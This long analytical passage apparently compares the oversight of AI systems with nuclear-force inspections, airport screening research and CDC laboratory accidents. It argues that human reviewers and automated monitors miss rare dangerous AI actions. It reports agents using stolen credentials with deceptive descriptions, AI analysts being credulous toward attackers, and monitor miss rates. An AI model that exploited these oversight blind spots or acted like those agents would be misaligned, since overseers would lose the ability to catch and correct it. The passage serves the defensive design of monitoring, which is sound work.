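The *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, describes how the checks had weakened. Crews had once put signs on several sides of a harmless pylon and orange cones around it. No written rule required this, and at Minot crews had come to use only a sheet of paper. That morning the harmless pylon had its paper signs and the other pylon had none, but nobody noticed. The checklists told crews to "verify which payload is installed", and some of them did not think this required looking at the payload. The term "false positive" in OpenAI's 30-minute rule is similarly open to interpretation.

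The bomber stood at Minot overnight without the extra guards that nuclear weapons require. After landing at Barksdale, it sat for another nine hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*. The Barksdale handling crew then became the first to follow the ordinary checking procedure, which was enough to reveal the warheads.

The Air Force told the Senate Armed Services Committee that there had never been an unsafe condition and that the weapons had always been in the hands of its airmen (*Air Force Nuclear Security*, 2008). This resembles the self-serving accounts of near misses that Sagan found in earlier nuclear history. The warheads were never armed, and the crew could not have armed them. But in an emergency the crew could have dropped the missiles to save weight, without knowing that they carried nuclear warheads.

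About 25 people had failed to do something they were required to do. The Air Force removed seven leaders, including the wing commander at one of the bases, and temporarily withdrew the nuclear certification of 90 people.

### Why inspectors had not noticed

Minot's bomb wing had passed six nuclear safety inspections since 1996 and failed one, in 2003. Raaberg found no clear sign of lax procedures in the inspection reports. A small test came closer to revealing them in June 2007, when an evaluator checked a two-person handling crew without warning and the crew failed on opening a shelter and verifying missiles. One of the two, a sergeant, was on the team that moved the wrong pylon nine weeks later.

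Inspectors scheduled major inspections up to 18 months ahead, which gave units a better chance to prepare. An Air Force review found that many units picked their best people to take part. Tests of readiness for war sometimes required a wing to prepare just one aircraft. These inspections showed how well selected people performed with notice, whereas the June check showed how two people worked without warning. A single failed check is easy to dismiss as a bad day, and its significance is much clearer in hindsight.

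### Rules that people follow to no purpose

Minot fits the kind of decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, in which people do not do what the rules require. Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), call this a gap between policy and practice. They argue that a second gap, between means and ends, in which people follow the policy but it does not achieve its purpose, has become more common and matters more. Kroll and colleagues worry about this second gap in AI.

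Bromley and Powell expect organisations to follow procedures that are only weakly linked to their goals when nobody can easily tell whether an activity serves its goal. Organisations respond by monitoring and evaluating more, so their structures grow more complicated, they keep reforming themselves, and they divert resources from their main work.

Nuclear missile crews train for a task they hope never to perform, so their commanders can't judge them by how well they perform it. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, commanders came to rely on test scores instead.

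### Ninety per cent was not enough

Missile officers took three written tests a month, each with about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90%. In 2013 investigators looking into suspected drug offences found test answers on officers' phones. *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (James and Wilson, 2014) was given by Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, and Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who led the command responsible for the missiles. They said four officers had been at the centre of a group that shared answers by text message and photograph, possibly since November 2011.

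The officers who cheated could have passed without the answers. But commanders had in some cases decided promotions on test scores alone, so officers felt they had to get everything right. Promotion also offered relief from missile duty, because an officer who became an instructor did two shifts a month instead of eight.

An officer who has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly will pass about 99% of her tests but get a perfect score on only 40% of them. She will get three perfect scores in the same month about 6% of the time. A test like this works well for finding people who know too little, but it mostly measures luck when it is used to rank people who know nearly everything.

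The investigation also blamed mixed messages. Leaders demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" help for crew members who might fall short, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. A young officer could have thought that good colleagues shared answers.

By late March 2014, the Air Force had implicated 100 officers in cheating, at a base with roughly 200 missile officers. Its investigators had reviewed 88 cases, upheld the allegations in 79 and cleared nine officers. Some of the upheld allegations were against officers who knew about the cheating and did not report it. The Air Force removed nine commanders and other leaders, and the wing commander resigned. None of these leaders had taken part, but Wilson said they should have known what their crews were doing.

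Malmstrom's testing programme is a better example of Bromley and Powell's second gap than the cheating, because the cheats broke a rule. Squadrons gave the tests every month and recorded the results, but commanders could no longer tell much from the scores about who would perform well on duty. The scores did not reveal the cheating either. Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke Test Scores Fell Flat During Alleged Cheating* reports that average scores in the months then under investigation were among the year's lowest, though the tests varied in difficulty.

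After the discovery of the cheating, 472 missile officers across the force retook the test and 95.6% passed, a normal rate according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam*. The pass rate supports Wilson's claim that the officers knew enough to pass, but it cannot show whether officers at other bases had also cheated to turn a pass into a perfect score. Wilson said investigators had questioned crews elsewhere and found no evidence of it, but reporters at the briefing doubted that a problem he called systemic could have stayed at one base.

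The Navy had a similar case at its reactor training site in Charleston, where a review for the Department of Defense (2014) found that sailors believed their careers depended on one advanced exam. Elsewhere in the Navy's nuclear force, sailors said examiners made tests harder when too many people passed, because outsiders would otherwise call the programme lax. Even Naval Reactors, which was responsible for the Charleston training and is known for careful selection and honest self-criticism, could let a test lose its purpose.

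### When inspection becomes the mission

After the Minot incident, the Pentagon greatly increased inspections to make people follow the rules. The 2014 review found that the initial response was necessary and had repaired broken procedures, but that the increase had also encouraged a culture in which "inspection is the mission".

In 2013 the missile wing at Minot went through 32 inspections and similar exercises, which took more than 100 days, and received 59 official visits. A missile maintenance unit in Washington state recorded 100 outside inspections in a year. At some small units in Europe, a task could have more inspectors than people doing it.

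One person's mistake could make a whole wing fail an inspection, and failure brought more inspections, which left less time to train. Commanders also added new procedures after each fault so that inspectors would never find the same fault again. A senior sergeant told the reviewers that his people spent more time proving they did the job right than doing it.

Fear also made the inspections less informative. Wilson said fear had kept airmen from identifying and working on their weaknesses. An inspector can spot a missing signature but may miss a difficulty that a crew has learned to hide, so stricter inspection can improve the paperwork while managers learn less about the work.

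Unnecessary record-keeping continued after the Pentagon had cut most of it from the rules of its programme for confirming that people were fit for nuclear duty. The reviewers found no commander who had told staff to stop, and most commanders admitted that they kept the extra records to protect themselves from inspectors.

None of this proves that the response to Minot caused the cheating at Malmstrom, which may have had earlier causes. But the Defense Science Board had given a warning three and a half years after the Minot flight, when it recommended fewer inspections of nuclear units, as Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board*. The unannounced check of June 2007, which took two people's time and found the right fault, also suggests that the type of inspection matters more than the amount.

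### What the Air Force changed

The Air Force kept the 90% pass mark but stopped recording scores, so officers either passed or failed. It planned to assess crews every 17 months with written tests, a simulator and observation during a real shift. The Center for Public Integrity's *Air Force seeks less perfection in its nuclear missile corps* called the lower demand practical but disquieting, given the weapons involved. The worry seems overstated, since officers still had to reach the same level for duty. But without scores, the Air Force cannot tell from the tests if average knowledge slips from 99% to 92%. It would have to detect such a decline by watching crews at work.

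The Air Force had separated missile careers from space careers in 2013. The 2014 review recommended that officers be able to name three possible next careers and be sure of getting one of them. It also suggested special pay for regular duty in the missile fields, and promotion based on experience as a crew member, which would give good officers less reason to leave the work quickly. It recommended that inspectors report on headquarters as well as units, including any rules that got in a unit's way. The Air Force had recently overhauled its general inspections so that units could concentrate on daily work, but it had not yet made the same change to its nuclear safety inspections.

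The clearest evidence on whether such reforms last comes from the round after Minot. Larry Welch, a retired general who led the Defense Science Board's inquiry, told the Senate in 2008 that earlier fixes had not lasted because attention faded. Six years later he co-led the Pentagon's outside review (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2015), which found that attention had soon faded again. The Malmstrom reforms began with a list of nearly 400 possible actions, the kind of constant reform that Bromley and Powell predicted. Counting how many the Air Force completed would not show whether crews had become better at their jobs.

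### Measures that AI analysts could learn to satisfy

Oversight staff at AI companies could respond to measures in the same way. This is an inference, not something the companies have reported, but some of the measures a manager would naturally choose look vulnerable.

One measure is the share of alerts that an analyst closes on time. Dismissing an alert is usually the quickest way to close it, so an analyst who spends a day on two strange requests to a package server would rank below a colleague who cleared forty alerts unread. OpenAI's rule for its most severe alerts counters this incentive, since an unresolved alert should lead to a pause. The rule would offer less protection if managers also counted how many pauses turned out to be unnecessary.

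Counting completed evaluations has a similar weakness. A team judged by that count would have good reason to prioritise fixing delays, like the one Anthropic reported in 2024, over fixing weak tests.

Staffing figures can also be misleading. The 2014 review described a unit with nearly 100% of its posts filled but only 40% of the experienced people it needed and 140% of the apprentices. An on-call rota could likewise have a name in every slot but too few experienced people.

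Even seeded tests could go wrong if a company used them to rank individuals, because analysts would then have a reason to tell one another which alerts were fake. They would have less reason to do so if the company used the results to find weak tools and training, and kept individual scores out of promotion decisions.

AI companies have one advantage over the Air Force because their analysts judge real alerts every day, whereas missile officers never perform the task they train for. A manager can reopen some of the alerts, read the transcripts and assess whether the analyst made a sensible decision with the information available. That takes an experienced person several hours, which is probably why managers would be tempted to use a closure rate instead.

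## How airport screeners and other monitors miss rare threats

A careful analyst with no quota for closing alerts can still miss the one that matters. Psychologists have studied this problem since the Second World War, first with radar operators and later with people who search X-rays for weapons or tumours. They have found that people miss more targets as a long watch goes on (the vigilance decrement) and miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect). Rest does little to reduce the low-prevalence effect.

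### Two hours at the clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force recruited the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well radar operators kept watch. In the test he published in 1948, volunteers watched a large dial whose pointer moved in small jumps, about one a second. At irregular moments, roughly twelve times in half an hour, the pointer jumped twice as far, and the volunteer had to press a button. A session usually lasted two hours. Mackworth found that operators lost about 10 to 15% of their efficiency after 30 minutes, and the air force shortened their shifts.

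A double jump is over in a second, but an alert in a queue stays on the screen until somebody closes it. How long someone has been watching therefore matters most for staff who follow a risky test live, because an analyst working through a queue can take a break without missing anything.

Short watches are expensive if analysts rest between them. An institution whose analysts alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest would need twice as many of them to cover the same night. Rotation costs less because analysts can spend the half-hour away from the screen on other work, such as writing up earlier cases.

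### When one picture in a hundred holds a target

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, a task somewhat like reading luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

The researchers then mixed common targets with rare ones, so that the volunteers often found something. They missed 11% of the common targets, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the very rare ones. An analyst who deals all day with models that cheat on tests may likewise be no better prepared to spot an escape.

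Tiredness does not explain these results. Fleck and Mitroff ran a similar experiment in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. Half the volunteers began with the rare targets and half finished with them, and the order made no systematic difference. The program also offered a break every 200 pictures, but volunteers still missed 31% of targets when 2% of pictures contained one, compared with 10% when half the pictures did.

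Experts also miss more when targets are rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers added 100 breast X-rays, half of them showing cancer, to a hospital's normal work over many months. The radiologists, who had agreed to take part, missed 30% of the cancers. This was more than double the miss rate for the same set in a laboratory, where half the images showed cancer. Wolfe suggests that rarity might account for perhaps half the errors in cancer screening.

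*Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found the same pattern among US airport staff. The screeners examined five sets of bags, and threats were common only in the fourth. They did better on that set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth, when threats were rare again, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*.

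Real threats are much rarer than one in a hundred. In data from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players search luggage, 30 banned items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

In covert tests at US airports in 2015, screeners missed as many as 95% of the banned items that undercover testers tried to get past security, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The low-prevalence effect cannot fully explain this miss rate, because the results of covert tests also depend on the scanners, the hand searches and how well the testers know the checkpoint's weaknesses. The tests also had no comparison group of screeners who encountered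 threats often.

### Why people miss what they are looking for

Kunar, Rich and Wolfe list three reasons people miss rare targets. The first is that people stop searching too early. After many pictures with no target, they learn that a quick look is usually enough, and they start to give up sooner than it takes to find a target. In triage, an analyst might make the same mistake by reading the two-line summary and never opening the transcript.

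People also change how much evidence they require. Suppose an analyst rates how suspicious each alert is from 0 to 10. If half of all alerts were real, she might escalate anything above 5, but after months of harmless ones she might wait for an 8. She still notices the same details but now dismisses the sixes and sevens. Psychologists call this a shift in her decision criterion. They distinguish it from a loss of sensitivity, which would make her less able to tell real alerts from false ones. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that studies consistently find mainly a change of criterion.

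That change is reasonable if the aim is to minimise mistakes. When fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, an analyst who dismisses all of them unread will be right more than 99% of the time. Dismissing them all is still a bad policy, because a missed break-in does far more harm than a wasted hour.

The third cause is haste in answering. Fleck and Mitroff gave half their volunteers a key for reversing their previous answer. This group missed 27% of the rare targets before corrections and 10% after. Many people had seen the target and pressed "absent" out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity itself would cause many misses in slower work such as radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. The later hospital experiment suggests that they were too optimistic, but the correction key is still one of the simplest remedies tried. A triage tool could let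 analysts reopen a recently closed alert without giving a reason.

A newer explanation is that people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls and asked them after a quarter of the searches whether their minds had been on the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect.

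Mind wandering is hard to reconcile with early stopping, because people generally decide faster that a picture is empty when targets are rare, but people whose minds had wandered took longer. The two may happen at different moments. Managers might restore attention with varied work and breaks, but these would not change an analyst's belief that alerts are nearly always harmless.

### Remedies that failed and one that helped

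Attempts to reduce misses simply by making people look harder have a poor record. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of them.

| What researchers tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Using an eye tracker to show people where they had not looked | No more thorough search and no fewer misses of rare targets |
| Filming people while they searched | Better detection overall, but rare targets still fared worse than common ones |
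| Showing half the picture at a time | No reduction in the effect |
| Making people wait before answering | The effect remained |
| Asking which item looked most like the target | The effect disappeared, but people picked an item in every harmless picture too |

The last method would stop an airport queue, but it might suit the review of alerts, because nobody is waiting for an analyst to finish. Each analyst could name the most suspicious alert of the shift and pass it to a colleague for a full investigation. A second person is needed because the effect returned when researchers asked people to decide whether the item they had picked was a target.

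Feedback can make screeners more likely to miss rare threats. A screener who is told after every bag whether she was right will learn how rare threats are, because nearly all the bags are harmless. Caruso and colleagues cite a study of road hazards in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback. An AI company should therefore be wary of using a dashboard to praise analysts for long runs of correct dismissals. Telling analysts mainly about their misses makes them more willing to report threats, but it can go too far. When researchers exaggerated the number of misses in a simulated breast-screening task, people became too ready to report cancer.

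A short run of common targets with feedback helps people find rare ones, if the feedback stops when targets become rare again. People then seem to carry on as though targets were still common. This method was the only one of seven remedies that worked in an earlier set of experiments by Wolfe's group, and it also produced more false alarms.

### Fake guns in real bags

Airports already use a related method called Threat Image Projection, software that adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take extra training. Many countries require such a system, mainly for training and monitoring, but Becker and his co-authors wanted to know whether fake threats also help people find real ones.

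In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in pictures, 10% of which contained a T. Scattering 50 known targets among 250 ordinary searches raised detection of the ordinary targets, with no significant increase in false alarms. A later experiment tracked people's eye movements as they searched for either a T or an O. Detection rose from 68% to about 76%. People looked first at shapes that resembled the targets they had seen most often in the tests, but they did not examine more items before giving up.

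When every test contained a T, people got better at finding Ts but no better at finding Os. A company that built all its seeded tests from the July message board would probably train its analysts to notice agents writing to one another, but it might not make them any better at noticing an agent that steals a password. The shapes of guns and bombs change slowly, but AI models find new ways to escape, so someone would have to keep inventing new tests.

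The Os also point to a measurement problem. An analyst's score on familiar tests may rise while her ability to spot anything unfamiliar stays the same, and the company would see only the score.

Seeded tests can also teach staff that a strange alert is probably a drill. Airports avoid this by telling screeners as soon as they report a fake item, so a screener who gets no such message knows the alert is not a drill. A triage tool should do the same, since many of OpenAI's alerts have reportedly come from the company's own tests.

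### A second reader

Many breast-screening programmes have two people read each X-ray. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cancers to the workload did not improve sensitivity over double reading. Some experiments found that second readers reduced the low-prevalence effect, but others did not, and Becker and colleagues warn that the cost may be prohibitive.

Part of the trouble is that each reader can rely on the other, as Minot's tow drivers relied on the handling team. If the readers worked independently, though, some loss of care would be tolerable. If one careful reader misses 30% of threats, two independent readers would each have to miss more than about 55% before the pair did worse than the careful reader alone.

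A greater danger is that both analysts miss the same things, because they have had the same training or because the second has seen the first one's verdict. Hiding that verdict takes no extra work. Choosing at random which dismissals get a second reading, without telling the first analyst, would also give her less reason to rely on a second reading.

### A million sessions a day

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how these problems combine in AI oversight. Suppose a company runs one million AI sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous. Its automated monitor is excellent by most standards, catching 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flagging only 0.1% of the rest.

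It produces nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. At five minutes each, the 1,009 alerts take 84 hours to review, which is a full day's work for 14 people if each can manage six hours of close reading. Only 0.9% of the alerts are real, so a reviewer who handles 72 a day will see a real one about every day and a half. That 0.9% is close to the rate at which Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of targets.

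If the reviewers also miss 30%, they catch an average of 6.3 of the nine real alerts each day. They never see the tenth dangerous session because the monitor misses it. The company therefore catches 63% of dangerous sessions, even though its monitor flags 90% of them. It may prevent harm in fewer still, since a correct alert may not lead to a quick stop, as OpenAI found on 20 September.

| Arrangement | Dangerous sessions caught, out of 10 | Review time per day |
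|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss nothing | 9.0 | 84 hours |
| Reviewers miss 30% | 6.3 | 84 hours |
| Reviewers miss 30%, but the monitor catches 99% | 6.9 | 84 hours |
| Reviewers miss 10% | 8.1 | 84 hours |
| Two independent reviewers, each missing 30% | 8.2 | 168 hours |

Reducing the reviewers' misses would help more here than improving the monitor's catch rate, which engineers might naturally try to do. Halving the monitor's false alarms would also help more than it seems, because it would leave about 509 alerts, 1.8% of them real, and free 42 hours for reading the most suspicious ones twice.

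Adding 50 seeded tests a day would raise the share of alerts worth catching from 0.9% to about 5.6%. Reviewing the tests would take a little over four hours, less than one extra person's workday. The benefit is uncertain because alerts worth catching would still be rarer than in Becker's experiments. Raising the share to half, as in the laboratory's easy condition, would require about 990 seeded tests a day and nearly double the work.

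The tests would be more certain to measure the team's miss rate. The company cannot work out this rate from real alerts, because it does not know which ones the reviewers wrongly dismissed. After 20 days it would have 1,000 seeded results, enough to estimate the rate to within about three percentage points.

The results would be much less reliable for individuals. Each of 15 reviewers would have seen about 67 tests, so someone whose true miss rate is 30% could easily appear to miss anywhere from 19% to 41%. A manager who ranked reviewers on a month's results would mostly be ranking them by luck, as the Air Force did with missile officers whose scores were nearly perfect.

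### Ninety-seven per cent approved

People who supervise AI agents face a similar problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes the result as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

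A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless and should be approved. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they don't approve everything. But they may reject a plan only because they prefer a different approach, and having a preference is easier than recognising a dangerous command. A seeded test is needed to find out whether people read the requests, and Anthropic commissioned one.

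A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This decline looks like Mackworth's, but testers who had worked for longer had also seen more harmless requests, so either time on the task or the rarity of harmful requests could have caused it. The testers were working in a test environment and not on their own code, so they had less to lose than most real users, who may be more careful. On the other hand, the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, and a quarter of real users' interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission requests.

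In Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, an automated check approves or blocks each action. It blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands and did not get worse as sessions went on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since fewer interruptions make the product more useful, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

The testers were less likely to catch the commands that auto mode missed. They caught only six of those 116 commands, or 5%, compared with 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked. A person acting as a second checker after auto mode would therefore have raised total detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%, far less than two independent checkers would achieve. The commands that auto mode missed may have been harder for anyone to recognise.

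Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, possibly according to the task.

The first version of auto mode missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and Anthropic still advises people to review risky changes to important systems themselves. They would do this better if they weren't also sent hundreds of requests that aren't worth reading.

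### Analysts that believed the suspects

AI tools can read far more than people, but they have weaknesses of their own. The three investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days at OpenAI to review about 1,300 transcripts. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) estimates that the transcripts were as long as 10,000 novels, so each investigator would have had to read the equivalent of more than 500 novels a day.

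METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened when the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators could not have read all the original material themselves, and the agents' output, though shorter, was still too long to check properly.

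The AI analysts also tended to accept the attackers' point of view. "I would say that the dominant thing was it was very credulous," Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told reporters, as quoted by The Indian Express. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-sounding description. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the other attackers were.

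The analysts were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that about 5% of the attacking agents also ran on. METR found no case of an analyst lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. METR thought that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI.

One defence is to withhold an agent's explanations from the system that checks its actions. Auto mode's check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanation of why a command is safe. The check performed worse when Anthropic included the agent's messages and the results of its commands. Even without them, it made a mistake similar to that of METR's second analyst. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but accepted something that looked like consent, such as a user's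 vague request to tidy up.

This defence works for deciding whether to block an action, but METR could not use it to find out why agents had joined an attack, because that required reading what the agents had written. For that kind of work, comparing results from two different models would at least show a person where to look, and a company could do the same for safety research.

### Who watches the monitor

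Automated monitors remove some of the attention problem because they don't get tired, but the rest remains with the people who check them, who may face rarer and harder cases than before. Claude Code's auto mode, for example, goes back to asking the user to approve actions if it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. The user may not have examined a request for weeks, and now has to judge the actions of an agent that has just tried several things the software blocked as dangerous.

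Checking what a monitor lets through is harder still. In the example of a million sessions, the monitor misses one dangerous session a day among about 999,000 unflagged ones. If staff read a random 1,000 of the unflagged sessions every day, they would come across a missed one about once in 1,000 days, and they might not recognise it.

Reading sessions at random can still uncover a common fault, such as a whole training environment that the monitor does not cover. But to find out how often the monitor misses rare dangers, the company would have to plant known dangerous sessions among the ordinary ones and count how many the monitor flags. Someone would then need to look closely at each planted session it missed. There would be far fewer of these than the 1,009 alerts, and all of them would deserve attention.

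## How biological containment laboratories follow safety rules in daily work

Microbiologists, like the staff who check AI monitors, often have to treat something as safe because a test found nothing. In June 2014, scientists at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tested anthrax they had tried to kill, saw nothing grow, and moved it to laboratories not equipped for live anthrax. Less than a month later, the CDC's leaders learned that another of their laboratories had shipped a deadly flu virus by mistake. Both laboratories had trained staff and written procedures, but neither had an approved procedure for the task that went wrong.

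### The people in a high-containment laboratory

Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, and the most dangerous organisms require level 3 or 4. The principal investigator, the scientist in charge, chooses the experiments and is responsible for the people who do them. A biosafety officer reviews the plans, recommends protective equipment, trains staff and inspects the laboratory. An institutional committee decides whether the work may go ahead. *To Hive or to Hold* (Huising, 2015) describes a large American university where the chief biosafety officer also chaired this committee.

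New staff train before they enter high containment, then learn specific procedures by working beside a colleague. Biosafety officers also learn mostly on the job, and their professional accreditation requires at least six years of responsible experience. The United States has only a few thousand biosafety officers. According to *The Making of a Biosafety Officer* (Gillum, 2023), an estimated 54% are over 50, so many officers with knowledge that no manual contains will soon retire.

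US law also requires people who handle "select agents", organisms and toxins listed as especially dangerous, to pass an FBI background check called a Security Risk Assessment. For the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, the laboratory must also assess each person's reliability before and after giving them access. These checks are meant to keep out people who might steal or misuse an agent. They could not have prevented the accidents of 2014, which began with ordinary mistakes.

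### Anthrax that was supposed to be dead

Staff at CDC's bioterrorism response laboratory wanted to know whether a machine that identifies bacteria by their proteins could detect anthrax faster than existing methods. The machine was in a lower-containment laboratory, so they had to kill the bacteria first. They borrowed a method colleagues had used on *Brucella*, which, unlike anthrax, does not form spores. Anthrax spores can survive chemicals that kill ordinary cells.

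According to CDC (2014), on 5 June a fairly new scientist treated eight kinds of dangerous bacteria while a second scientist watched to learn the procedure. The first scientist had trained for level 3 but had never done this procedure with dangerous organisms. After ten minutes of treatment, they put samples on plates of growth medium. The colleagues who supplied the method recommended waiting 48 hours for growth, but after a telephone conversation the first scientist understood that 24 hours was enough. Nothing had grown by then, and the scientist moved the rest of the material, which had now been in the chemicals for 24 hours, out of high containment.

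The scientist meant to sterilise the plates and throw them away, but had trouble opening the steriliser's door and put them back in the incubator. On 13 June the second scientist found anthrax growing on one of them. CDC concluded that nobody would have discovered the problem if the plates had gone into the steriliser.

About 75 staff were soon being monitored or taking antibiotics, according to MLO's *CDC lab determines possible anthrax exposures; staff provided antibiotics/monitoring* (2014). CDC later narrowed the group, advising 29 people who might have inhaled spores to keep taking antibiotics, according to CIDRAP's *CDC scales back risk group in anthrax lab breach*. Nobody fell ill, and CDC thought it extremely unlikely that anyone had been exposed to live anthrax.

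Later experiments showed that a clear plate was weak evidence that all the spores in a sample were dead. In one, CDC treated 50,000 spores for 24 hours, and four colonies still grew. If staff had tested a tenth of such a sample, the plate would have stayed clear about two times in three, however long they waited, because all four surviving spores would have been in the other nine-tenths.

CDC named the lack of a written study plan approved by senior staff as the overriding cause of the anthrax incident. A reviewer could have asked why the experiment needed a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have done. A reviewer who knew the literature could have pointed to two published methods that filtered out the spores. The scientist had filtered half the samples, but only to test whether filtering affected the machine's results, and the anthrax grew on the unfiltered plate.

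The same laboratory had sent out live anthrax in 2006. It responded with new quality checks and a rule that the principal investigator must sign for shipments of DNA from dangerous bacteria. The 2014 shipment contained protein samples, so the signature rule did not cover it. The scientist knew that the laboratory always filtered DNA samples from anthrax, but assumed that protein samples did not need filtering because the borrowed method did not include it. Anthropic made a similar mistake when it searched its records for incidents like the last one and overlooked a false tip to the police.

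### Forty-seven days to report a virus

The flu accident began on 17 January 2014, when a CDC scientist grew two kinds of bird flu on the same morning. One, H9N2, usually causes mild disease in poultry. The other, a strain of H5N1, kills poultry and is also very dangerous to people. Some H5N1 got into the H9N2 culture.

| Date in 2014 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| 12 March | CDC ships the culture to a government poultry laboratory, believing it to be pure H9N2 |
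| 23 May | The poultry laboratory, whose chickens have died unexpectedly, tells the CDC team leader about the H5N1. The team confirms it the same day |
| 23 June | A second CDC team asks about odd results from the same culture, and the team leader tells the branch chief |
| 2 July | The division director hears |
| 9 July | The division reports the accident to CDC's select agent officials, and CDC's leaders hear |

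The scientist described working with the H9N2 first, then fully cleaning the cabinet, then working with the H5N1, which would have taken at least 90 minutes. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) compares this account with records from the electronic card readers and the sign-out sheet, which show that the scientist left the suite 51 minutes after last visiting the freezer, including time for a shower. The scientist admitted hurrying to get to a noon meeting and had kept no notes of how the work was done. The whole division was also under pressure to produce data for a World Health Organization meeting on vaccines, for which it usually supplied half to three-quarters of the material.

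The branch had more than 500 documents in its quality system. A quick search turned up two procedures for growing virus in the same type of cell, one with a control that the other lacked. But the laboratory had no approved procedure for handling two kinds of flu on the same day.

The team leader did not report the contamination in May because the virus had never left laboratories built to contain it. The official guidance covered theft, loss and release, and the incident didn't seem to be any of these. The leader worried first that the mistake had wasted a colleague's resources. Staff had taken online training with practice scenarios about reporting, but none resembled this incident. The misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents was similarly hard to fit into the company's incident categories.

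CDC knew of no human exposure to the H5N1. But the second team had used the culture without knowing it was contaminated, and nobody told them until a month after the first team had confirmed the contamination. CDC criticised the team leader's judgement, but it also found its own guidance ambiguous and its select agent office understaffed. That office had four people for the main campus, and its head also had duties at other sites.

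### What the outside advisers found

Outside experts reviewed laboratory safety at the CDC, mostly in August and September 2014, according to CIDRAP's *Review panel finds CDC weak on lab safety*. CDC's *Recommendations of the Advisory Committee to the Director Concerning Laboratory Safety* (2015), published that January, called the leadership's commitment to safety "inconsistent and insufficient at multiple levels". Many employees regarded safety as separate from the agency's real work, and staff at biosafety levels 3 and 4 gave the most negative answers in the review.

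Most safety training had moved online, and CDC had no central programme in which an instructor watched people work. CDC's biosafety committee reviewed only research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The plan to extract protein from ordinary anthrax would probably not have reached the committee, even if somebody had written it down.

Many scientists saw the safety office as a compliance office that knew too little about laboratories, and those in some divisions had almost no contact with it. A significant share of staff feared consequences for themselves or for CDC if they reported an accident. Scientists involved in the flu case told the advisers that they had worried about breaking the select agent rules, but none mentioned worrying about biosafety. The advisers suspected that some laboratories were putting security law ahead of preventing infections.

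The advisers recommended punishing people only for failing to report. In its report on the anthrax accident, CDC had promised "appropriate personnel action" against anyone who contributed to the accident or could have prevented it. In the flu case, that broader threat gave both the scientist who rushed the work and the team leader who kept quiet a reason to say nothing. Under the advisers' rule, the scientist could have admitted rushing the same day without risk, while the team leader could have faced discipline for not reporting.

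### What can go down the drain

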